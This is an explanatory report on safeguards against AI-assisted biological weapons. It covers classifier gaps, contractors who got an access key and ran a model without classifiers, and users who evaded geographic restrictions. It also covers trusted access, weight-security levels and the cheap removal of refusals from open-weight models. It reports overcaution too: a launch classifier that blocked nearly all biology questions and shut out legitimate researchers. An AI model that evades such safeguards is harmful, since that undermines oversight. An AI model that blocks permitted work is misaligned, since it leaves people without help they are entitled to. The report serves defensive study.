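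The evidence is weaker for the people best placed to cause harm. Subtraction gives 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, and an attacker who had taken a red-teaming job would be hidden among them. Staff read 30. By the same reasoning as in the example of 300 attempts, finding nothing in a random 30 is consistent with up to about 34 bad transcripts among the 378. Reading the other 348 would have shown whether any were bad, with little extra work. The length of conversations is also only partly reassuring, because the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges in total and could have spread a long project over many short conversations.

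Misuse through this route was probably rare or absent, because few people want such a weapon and fewer would have known that the classifiers were off. But the February rating, which Anthropic has since corrected, did not count the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company also says the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic learned of another failure in April 2026, when an outside tip led it to contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key let them use Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day, but it had not detected the intrusion on its own.

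Bounty hunters attack a model with the classifiers switched on, so they could not have discovered either problem. Anthropic says it published the failures partly so that other developers would check their own systems for the same gaps.

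## Access for legitimate scientists and detection of suspect users

A classifier that resists every known jailbreak can still be unable to tell what a request is for. The same question may come from a drug company or from someone planning an attack, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains with two examples. Anyone making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

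Asking users about their purpose helps only a little, because a capable attacker will give a respectable one, and a user who openly asks for a weapon is probably an amateur. Some researchers may not know the real purpose of their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, assumed they were doing basic research or defensive work.

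A developer can block most of the subject for everyone or loosen the rules for people it has vetted. Anthropic began with the first approach for Claude Fable 5 and has since added the second.

### The cost of blocking biology

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost every question about biology, and a less capable model answered instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal". Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some benign requests at first. Complaints followed quickly. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a company spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards were too stringent.

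Anthropic's defence is that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. That trade-off probably benefited programmers and hurt biologists. It also had a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Their complaints probably weren't only about biology, since Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards interrupted people too.

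In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. If the launch version sent nearly all biology questions to the weaker model, roughly 15 in every 100 still go there.

Those 15 are not a random sample, because the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. The change therefore did very little for virologists, though it helped patients asking about blood tests a great deal. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85 percent more narrowly, as a drop in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. The company had conceded in August that Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

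Refusal rates alone can mislead anyone comparing models, because a model that answers everything never refuses a legitimate scientist. A low rate is good only if the model still refuses the requests it should. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three research prompts that ask for the same kind of task but differ in risk, from benign through borderline to dual-use, meaning useful for good or harm. It also includes 15 prompts that a model should refuse, and at least three models answered some of them.

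None of these figures measures lost research. A count of refusals doesn't show how often biologists give up on a blocked question or spend an extra week on it.

### Checking the person as well as the question

Under trusted access, a developer loosens some restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI has several such programmes. The one described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models and is open only to organisations. An applicant must show who it is and describe research that fits its institution's mission. It must also declare that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against abuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. If it suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time and can suspend access without a refund.

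GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-sciences model, has stricter access conditions. When it launched in April 2026, only enterprise customers in the United States could apply. According to The Decoder, they needed legitimate research with a clear public benefit, safeguards against abuse, and a secure environment limited to approved users. In September, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). University laboratories in the United States have a separate plan (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

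Approved users still face some restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a programme for selected institutions in which approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the company still blocks help with weaponisation and monitors for abuse. OpenAI admits there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

Anthropic's version is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members can use Claude Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards than Fable 5.1 has, but all other safeguards stay in place. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had enrolled only the first participants, and only US organisations could use the model. In a separate announcement, Anthropic told scientists that other biology and chemistry researchers still had to use the Opus models.

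Google DeepMind's plans are less definite. It "will look to provide" a new British laboratory with trusted access to Gemini and the company's specialised science models, according to the announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

These programmes suit large institutions best. A university or drug company probably already has someone who handles insider threats, but a four-person laboratory may not, even if its work is harmless. The checks also depend heavily on what applicants declare about themselves. A scientist with a real post and project can still misuse the access, so the companies keep monitoring approved users.

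### Five cases from Anthropic's own service

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five groups of users whose work could support biological weapons development. The company believes no private firm had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Case | User | What the user wanted from Claude | Effect of the biology classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
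| 1 | A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military ties | A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the application, but later editing work got through |
| 2 | A researcher studying how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A reseller with more than a dozen customers, one linked to a state laboratory | A complete grant application on how certain viruses evade immunity | None |
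| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom components and a system for designing new ones, for medical purposes | Little |
| 5 | A researcher in a national programme | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports | Little |

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request in May 2026. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, and this mismatch helped persuade Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. In the third case, the text of the application was not alarming by itself because it concerned weakening a virus. An Opus 5 user had drafted all of it in about an hour. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to infrastructure shared with a network of fake accounts it had already banned.

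Anthropic banned the accounts and used its findings to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also worked with partners to shut down the networks carrying the traffic, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from other developers.

In the second case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the weaker models that Anthropic chose to leave without real-time classifiers. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and had limited effect. This supports its decision, although the company made that judgement itself.

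Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It says that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that a classifier therefore can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. The bans didn't depend on determining intent, because all five users had got round Anthropic's geographic restrictions. Anthropic gives those restrictions as its reason for the fourth and fifth bans. The cases therefore don't show what the company would do about a scientist doing the same work in Boston under her own name.

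### Experts, not isolated novices

The lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI are mainly about novices, but the users in these five cases were working scientists. Four of the cases had links to state institutions or state-funded research. Many of the obstacles that stop a novice would not have stopped these users, because they could judge the model's answers, and the group in the second case probably had samples of the virus.

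These cases are weak evidence about how common each kind of user is, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and had searched for state-linked users. One search covered 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search will find scientists, but a novice who asks for a weapon and is refused may never become a case study.

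The cases expose a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic built the classifier in the last two cases to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let the research on toxins and venoms through by design. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold may not close the gap, because a model could save a state laboratory months of work without replacing its experts.

Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. This would keep out anonymous accounts and resellers, which matters because every one of these users was hiding something. It would be less effective against a government programme whose scientists have real credentials. In that case, the institution itself may be the danger, and Anthropic would have to judge governments as well as applicants.

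The company also says it needs to retain some data to detect misuse, and the platform in the first case had used a service that kept no records. Yet eligible business customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system is ready. Under that system, customers will store their own conversations and, by default, do any human review themselves. A drug company guarding trade secrets has good reason to want this, but the arrangement works less well if the customer is misusing the model.

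### Warning signs held by different organisations

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) groups them by purpose: managing access to dangerous information, keeping materials from attackers, detecting misuse, and deterring attempts. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". Her colleague Sella Nevo argues in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that now is the time to build the defences.

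Controls on materials work whichever AI model an attacker used, which gives them an advantage over anything an AI company can do. They are most effective against a novice with no laboratory, and less effective against a state institute that already holds the pathogen, because it has much less to buy.

Detection is difficult because the signs are split between organisations, with an AI company seeing the questions and a DNA supplier seeing the order. If the first AI company refuses, a second may receive the next question without knowing about the refusal. The platform in Anthropic's first case was designed to make this happen. Each organisation may have too little evidence to justify acting, even if the combined record would be alarming.

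An example with invented numbers shows how much combining the signs could help. Suppose an AI company flags 100,000 users, of whom 100 want a weapon. A DNA supplier independently flags orders from half of those 100 and from one in 200 of the innocent users. The users flagged by both organisations then include 50 dangerous people and about 500 innocent ones, so the dangerous share rises from one in 1,000 to one in 11.

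But the two flags would be correlated, because the innocent people an AI company flags include many virologists, and virologists order unusual DNA. If the supplier flagged one in ten of these innocent users instead of one in 200, about 10,000 of them would be on both lists, and only one in 200 people on both lists would be dangerous. Combined records would help investigators decide whom to look at first, but they wouldn't justify punishing anyone automatically.

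They would also be intrusive. Unpublished research ideas are valuable, and a scientist may not want a DNA supplier to know what she asked a chatbot. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), a journal paper, lists screening metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis among its priorities. If the customer supplied the log with the order, the AI company would not have to send its users' records to anyone. An attacker could still withhold or forge a log, so suppliers would need a way to verify logs and a rule for orders without one.

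An AI company that shares its suspicions about a user reveals to its rivals who its customers are and what they are working on. If several companies agreed to refuse the same customer, they might also face claims under competition law. A scientist flagged by mistake at one company could lose access to all of them, with no obvious place to appeal. But if a company keeps its warnings to itself, a customer it turns away may go to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

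Sharing account details and patterns of evasion, but not conversations unless an investigator has a specific reason to request them, would reduce both problems. Anthropic already shares findings case by case. The operator in its first case returned quickly, which suggests that this approach is too slow. The case also suggests that matching names would do little to stop people who keep registering under new identities.

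### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that it calls the first of its kind in the world. The lab will receive £100 million of a £165 million national programme, and the rest will pay for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

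The lab is mainly a large-scale use of trusted access for defence. It will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI contributes through Rosalind Biodefense, its programme to sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers of such defences. Faster detection and better vaccines would help against natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and they don't require anyone to work out what a chatbot user intended.

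If the companies give the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of the lab's announced resources. Credits also cost a company less than their list price and can be spent only on its own models. Relying on these companies could make the lab less willing to criticise them, though testing their safeguards is mainly the job of the separate AI Security Institute, which gets another £120 million in the same package. As Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* points out, it is still unclear how the lab will operate, including whether it will help collect warning signs from AI companies and DNA suppliers.

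## Protecting model weights, and the problem of open release

Classifiers, account bans and identity checks protect a model only while it runs on computers the developer controls. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of them, so the commitment also covers how the weights are stored. It requires that terrorists, whether alone or in an organisation, be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Developers of open-weight models give them to anyone who wants them, so no security measure can meet that requirement.

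### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out the security scale that several companies have since used. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from hacking to bribery. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

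| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Commercial security products, multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
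| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption during use, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The commitment calls for roughly SL3, because that is the level RAND considers necessary to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations. A lone terrorist with no hacking skill would probably fail against SL1 or SL2. Stopping a government takes SL4, or SL5 if the theft is one of its top priorities. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the equipment did not exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of detailed requirements for data centres at that level.

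Even SL3 might not satisfy the commitment as worded. RAND defines SL3 as security that "can likely thwart" its attackers, while the commitment requires that attackers be highly unlikely to succeed. RAND's estimates also apply to a single operation, and RAND warns that the risk adds up over many. If ten groups each had an independent 5 percent chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 percent.

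The commitment mentions only terrorists, but a developer also has to worry about a criminal gang that might sell the file or an angry employee who might post it online. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Once a thief has the file, using it is cheap. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with an estimated half a cent or less for each thousand tokens a model then processes.

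### How the main controls work

An insider may need no hacking skill to steal model weights, so one of RAND's main remedies is to give fewer people access. Some of its specialists insisted on a limit in the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

The risk of insider theft falls when fewer people can copy the weights. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal them in a given year, for money or under threat. The chance that at least one person with access would do it that year is about 63 percent if 1,000 people can copy the file, and about 3 percent if 30 can.

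If a second person has to approve each copy of the weights, a thief needs an accomplice. In the same example, the chance that the group contains at least two willing thieves is 26 percent with 1,000 people and about 1 in 2,400 with 30. The two would also have to find each other. Requiring a second approver therefore works far better when the group is already small.

Requiring a second person's approval works less well if that person approves requests without much thought. Anthropic describes this problem in another setting, where employees check its coding model's commands before they run. The check seems weak even against simple deceptions, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop paying attention.

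Developers can also limit how people use the weights. Most researchers need to run or adjust a model but don't need a copy of it. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a few dedicated machines and giving staff software that lets them work with the model without copying it. More people can then use the model safely, which reduces the conflict between security and convenience.

Limits on outgoing data exploit the size of the file. The time a thief needs is:

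**time = size of the file ÷ rate of transfer**

A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second and more than 18 days at a hundredth of that rate. The slower connection could still carry about 200 answers of 1,000 words every second, because text takes up little space. But a popular service needs far more capacity than that, and a thief might hide the copying in ordinary traffic. This may be why RAND's specialists argued so heatedly about limiting connection speeds. Some called it extremely useful and almost free of side effects, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

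Encryption protects stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine can then copy them. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data even during use. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next important step, although the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

Insider screening starts at SL3 with a programme to detect employees who may be a threat. At SL4, RAND adds vetting of investors and others with influence over the company, and occasional integrity tests for employees. RAND's specialists disagreed most about the controls that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

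Strong protection in one area can't make up for a gap in another. If a second copy of the weights sits on a poorly protected machine, a thief can steal that one and avoid the stronger defences around the first. Anthropic had the same kind of gap in a different safeguard when its contractor platforms ran without classifiers for eleven months.

### What the companies promise and exclude

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its model weights. A second employee must approve access, staff devices run only approved software, and users of privileged accounts must log in again every hour. The company also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. It enforces this limit in the network, whereas under RAND's SL4 it is built into hardware, which is harder for an intruder to switch off.

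The report lists three kinds of attacker that these controls are not meant to stop: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines the last group as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The term therefore covers employees in these positions whatever their skill, so the controls are not meant to stop the people who could most easily steal the weights.

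Anthropic's standard thus protects against most terrorist groups but falls short of RAND's SL3, which includes protection against insiders. Anthropic also promises less protection against states than it once did. Under its 2023 policy, which the Carnegie Endowment paper quotes, states should be unable to steal the weights "without significant expense".

Anthropic now recommends much stronger security for the industry as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the recommendations name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It describes its own security plans as public goals on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments".

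Anthropic publishes those goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, with some parts removed to avoid helping attackers. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects, and Anthropic marked it complete in April 2026 after choosing two and starting work on them. This met the goal as written but hasn't yet made the weights safer.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that once a model reached High, it would harden its security enough to stop thieves from getting around its other safeguards. Its April 2025 framework keeps the requirement for High models and describes the kinds of controls involved, such as restricted access and independent audits. The framework doesn't tie these controls to one of RAND's levels, so readers can't tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

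Google DeepMind does use RAND's scale, and its September 2025 framework recommends security in line with SL2 for a model that reaches its CBRN threshold. Google DeepMind reasoned that actors with few resources gain most from such a model but are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is plausible for a lone novice, but SL2 is a level below the one RAND assigns to well-resourced terrorist organisations. The reasoning also doesn't account for a more skilled thief who steals the weights and publishes them.

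Outsiders have confirmed little of this. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which independent auditors use to assess companies. Those standards cover general information security, and Anthropic had to extend them to cover model weights. No public audit appears to show which of RAND's levels any of the three companies has reached. A full account of the defences would help a thief, so some secrecy is reasonable, but an auditor could review the details in private and publish only the level.

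### Removing the safeguards from an open model

Guarding a copy of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them, so RAND's security report leaves out open-weight models. Any remaining protection has to be built into the model itself.

A RAND team led by Steph Guerra tested how well that protection holds in several open-weight models. In a 2026 interview with RAND, she said the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable actors could do it. The novices described in the companies' thresholds may not be among them, but only one capable person has to remove the safeguards, because anyone can copy a modified model as easily as the original.

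Another team, led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, found the same weakness in a larger group of models. It tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could get past the built-in protections of every one, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

However, removing the refusals may damage the model. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, reports that the results are uncertain for the largest models and that performance often suffers. RAND's finding about cost therefore doesn't show how well the altered models perform. A small loss of accuracy matters a great deal over months of advice, as the jailbreak calculation showed.

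Guerra also says that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path to an attack. Her study shows that the refusals in open models don't keep dangerous information from a capable person. The laboratory trials give more direct evidence on whether that person could then make a weapon.

Many open models refuse so few dangerous questions that a user who lacks the skill to tamper with them can often get an answer just by asking. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models from ten major developers, released between 2022 and 2026. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous biology questions, and the least cautious refused fewer than 10 percent. The most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half.

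### How far behind the open models are

SaferAI's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggests that the leading open models are also close behind closed ones in ability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish that part of the comparison. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its earlier name, Zhipu.

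Analysts estimate that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. That figure is an average over many kinds of work, and the gap in biology could be larger or smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI began applying their safeguards in May and July 2025, and released Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An open model a few months behind those two is probably more capable than the models that first led the companies to act. If so, the public can already download a model that ought to have safeguards by the companies' precautionary standard.

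Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within a day it replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The result shows how quickly an open model can catch up in at least one field, though being good at building web pages is no evidence of skill in virology.

Kimi K3's size makes misuse somewhat harder. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which even at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that people are more likely to run large models in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests have a better chance of working. A company that rents out the computers could also screen users' requests, though the developer cannot make it do this.

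Hardware becomes less of an obstacle over time. The Combating Terrorism Center explains that developers can use a large model to train a smaller one that keeps much of its performance on modest hardware. Computers also improve, and a published model remains available as they do.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could make an open model safer by never training it on the dangerous material. An attacker can undo a model's refusals and reach the knowledge still in its weights, but would have to supply any knowledge the model never had.

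O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, using a quick check to flag suspicious documents and a slower classifier to examine those more closely. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and compared them.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and performed as well as before on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with earlier protections.

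These results answer some of Karnofsky's doubts about filtering, since a filter evidently doesn't have to find every relevant text to make a difference. They only partly answer his fear of harming ordinary science, because a filtered model can keep its unrelated abilities and still become much less useful to a virologist. The developer also can't make an exception for a vetted scientist, as it could by loosening a classifier, because the model never learned the filtered material.

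The study's most important limitation is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Much of the theory is in published papers, which an attacker could give to the model. The attacker would then not need the model as a source of facts, but it might still explain them, combine them and help troubleshoot. Filtering should therefore help most with knowledge that is hard to find.

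The models were also tiny by current standards. A much larger one might infer some of the missing material from the general biology left in its training data. Results from a model of 6.9 billion parameters therefore don't show how well filtering would work for one 400 times as large.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Other researchers try to make the finished model resist tampering. They usually measure this by how many further training steps an attacker needs to restore the dangerous ability. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a few steps undo ordinary refusal training, while a method designed to resist tampering lasts for hundreds. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood thousands.

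This is progress, but an attacker can pay for more steps. The post argues that if an attacker has an AI model to help with the engineering, tamper resistance mostly just raises the attacker's costs. The result also applies only to the attacks that researchers tried. As with jailbreaks, somebody may find a better attack, but here the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

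Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will ever build truly tamper-resistant safeguards. She adds that closed models can be tampered with too, so a defence should never depend on a single measure. That is fair, but Anthropic can retrain a classifier when a tester reports a jailbreak, whereas the developer of an open model can only release a safer version and hope that people stop using the old one.

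### OpenAI's worst-case test

If an attacker can remove the safeguards, a developer should judge an open model by what it could do without them. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

To simulate a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to do as well as possible on biology tasks related to creating threats, and let it browse the web. It then compared this version with other models. Three independent expert groups reviewed the method and suggested improvements.

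The altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI considered below High. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it did not advance the open frontier by much. Both results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release.

This is a much better test than measuring how often the original model refuses, because it assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals. How reassuring the result is depends on how capable o3 was. By then o3 had outscored nearly all the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model could be weaker than o3 and still know a great deal. But novices who could use o3 and other leading models that summer were no better at the core laboratory tasks than those with only the internet. Overall, the evidence since then makes the release look defensible.

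The test also measured only what OpenAI could achieve in 2025. People later discover better ways to train and equip a model, and can apply them to weights published years earlier. The developer of a closed model would reassess it and add safeguards if necessary. The developer of an open model therefore needs a wider margin below the threshold at release, to cover the improvements that others will make.

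Few developers do anything comparable. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose four kinds of evaluation for the particular risks of open models. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four proposals, and most met none. A developer may have done tests it didn't publish, but outsiders then can't judge whether it considered what others could do with the weights.

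### The case for open release

Open models have large benefits, as the people most worried about misuse tend to acknowledge. Guerra calls them a central part of the AI ecosystem because they support open research and let organisations run their own models without relying on another company. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, says they enable breakthrough research and give more people access to powerful tools, but warns that nobody can recall a model once it is released.

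Open models also offer privacy. NTIA points out that users can run them without sharing data with the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. But this limits the developer's ability to monitor use, including an attacker's questions.

Open models also help scientists whom trusted access leaves out, such as those in small laboratories or in countries the companies don't serve. They help safety research too, since outsiders could not have done the tampering studies described here without the weights.

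Most of the benefits of open release do not depend on expert knowledge of dangerous viruses. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records loses nothing if its model is bad at virology. The best argument for filtering, despite its limits, is that it could preserve most of these benefits while removing some of the danger. Virologists would lose the most, but they also have the best claim to trusted access.

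### Marginal risk

Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little danger beyond that of existing models. If a comparable open model is already public, another may add very little, because anyone who wants help with a weapon can already get it from the first. OpenAI made this kind of argument when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models.

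Judging an open release by the risk it adds to existing models is sound for a single decision, but small additions accumulate when a developer compares each model only with the one before it. Equal test scores also don't mean equal danger, since a model that runs on a laptop is easier to misuse than one that needs a data centre. If a new model adds little risk because people already have one like it, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason, so a developer can't weigh the full benefits of openness against only the extra risk.

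Anterola and colleagues' multiplier for exposure offers a way to include the form of release in the comparison. Suppose society would tolerate one unit of added harm a year, and a model adds 0.6 units through a public service. If open release triples the exposure, the same model adds 1.8 units and exceeds the limit. But nobody has measured the multiplier, and Anterola and colleagues say the evidence on how release conditions affect risk is the weakest part of their cyber model.

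The argument from marginal risk also applies to closed models. Once a comparable open model is public, the classifiers and security measures around a closed one provide less protection. For example, after Anthropic banned the platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude, it saw the operator send biology questions to more permissive models from other developers.

Safeguards on a closed model prevent more harm the further that model is ahead of the best open one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 5 percent chance of success with the best open model and would have a 6 percent chance with a closed model that had no safeguards. Safeguards on the closed model then prevent one success in every 100 attempts. If the closed model would instead raise the chance to 12 percent, they prevent seven. Safeguards therefore lose value as open models catch up.

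If open models eventually match every closed one, the safeguards mainly buy time:

**harm avoided = yearly harm without safeguards × months of delay ÷ 12**

If a new ability would lead to 0.3 successful attacks a year once anyone could use it, delaying its release by four months would prevent 0.1 attacks on average. That delay is worthwhile because a single attack could kill thousands, and each new generation of models brings a new delay. Governments can also use the time to improve DNA screening and vaccines, which would lower the yearly rate of attacks. But the attacker Karnofsky imagines has six months for the whole project, so a patient attacker could wait out a four-month delay.

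Even then, closed developers should keep their safeguards. A novice can use a hosted chatbot much more easily than an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. And if every developer based its safeguards on what the others allow, protection would fall to the level of the least careful one.

In its risk reports, Anthropic estimates both the marginal risk from its own systems and what it calls absolute risk, the danger if every developer had similar models and practices. A developer of open models could apply the same test by asking what would happen if everyone released equally capable models with equally little protection. A release that adds almost no risk today might still fail that test.

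The argument that a release adds little to the existing risk is weakest for the first open model to cross the threshold, because no earlier release offers the same help. That release would increase the danger most, nobody could reverse it, and every later developer could cite it to justify another release. Given the record that Paskov and colleagues describe, its developer might not have tested for the danger at all.

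## Delay, outside verification and law

An if-then commitment is hardest to keep when a model is ready before its safeguards are. The developer has to hold back a product it has already paid for while its competitors keep selling theirs. Karnofsky made the duty to delay part of the commitment. But he didn't expect voluntary promises to prevent a race between companies for long, and he thought success would depend on outside auditors and, eventually, law.

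### The first promises to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outpaced its safety procedures. OpenAI's framework of the same year limited both development and deployment. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, OpenAI would stop developing a model that still scored Critical after safeguards. Google DeepMind promised to put deployment or development on hold, but allowed itself to adopt "additional protocols" instead, such as more precise early-warning tests.

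Anterola and colleagues report that METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve company policies and for halting development in eight. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use loose phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it isn't clear who can veto a decision.

A company that isn't ready can also change the requirement. Anthropic narrowed the security half of its ASL-3 standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Of the insider threats, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded sophisticated insiders in general. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely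 to result from a universal jailbreak than from a theft. That argument is reasonable for novices. But Anthropic made the change so close to the release that outsiders can't tell whether it did so because the risk was small or because it couldn't meet the old standard in time.

### Escape clauses

Karnofsky worried that careful companies might stop while careless ones carried on and took the lead. He therefore accepted that early, voluntary commitments could contain an escape clause. He hoped nobody would need it soon, since the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in such commitments.

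Anthropic and OpenAI have both used clauses of this kind. The Anthropic entries in the table follow GovAI's account.

| Version | What a rival has to do | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Create an extreme emergency, for example by scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | Come close to building more capable models without following the commitment | Stop following the commitment |
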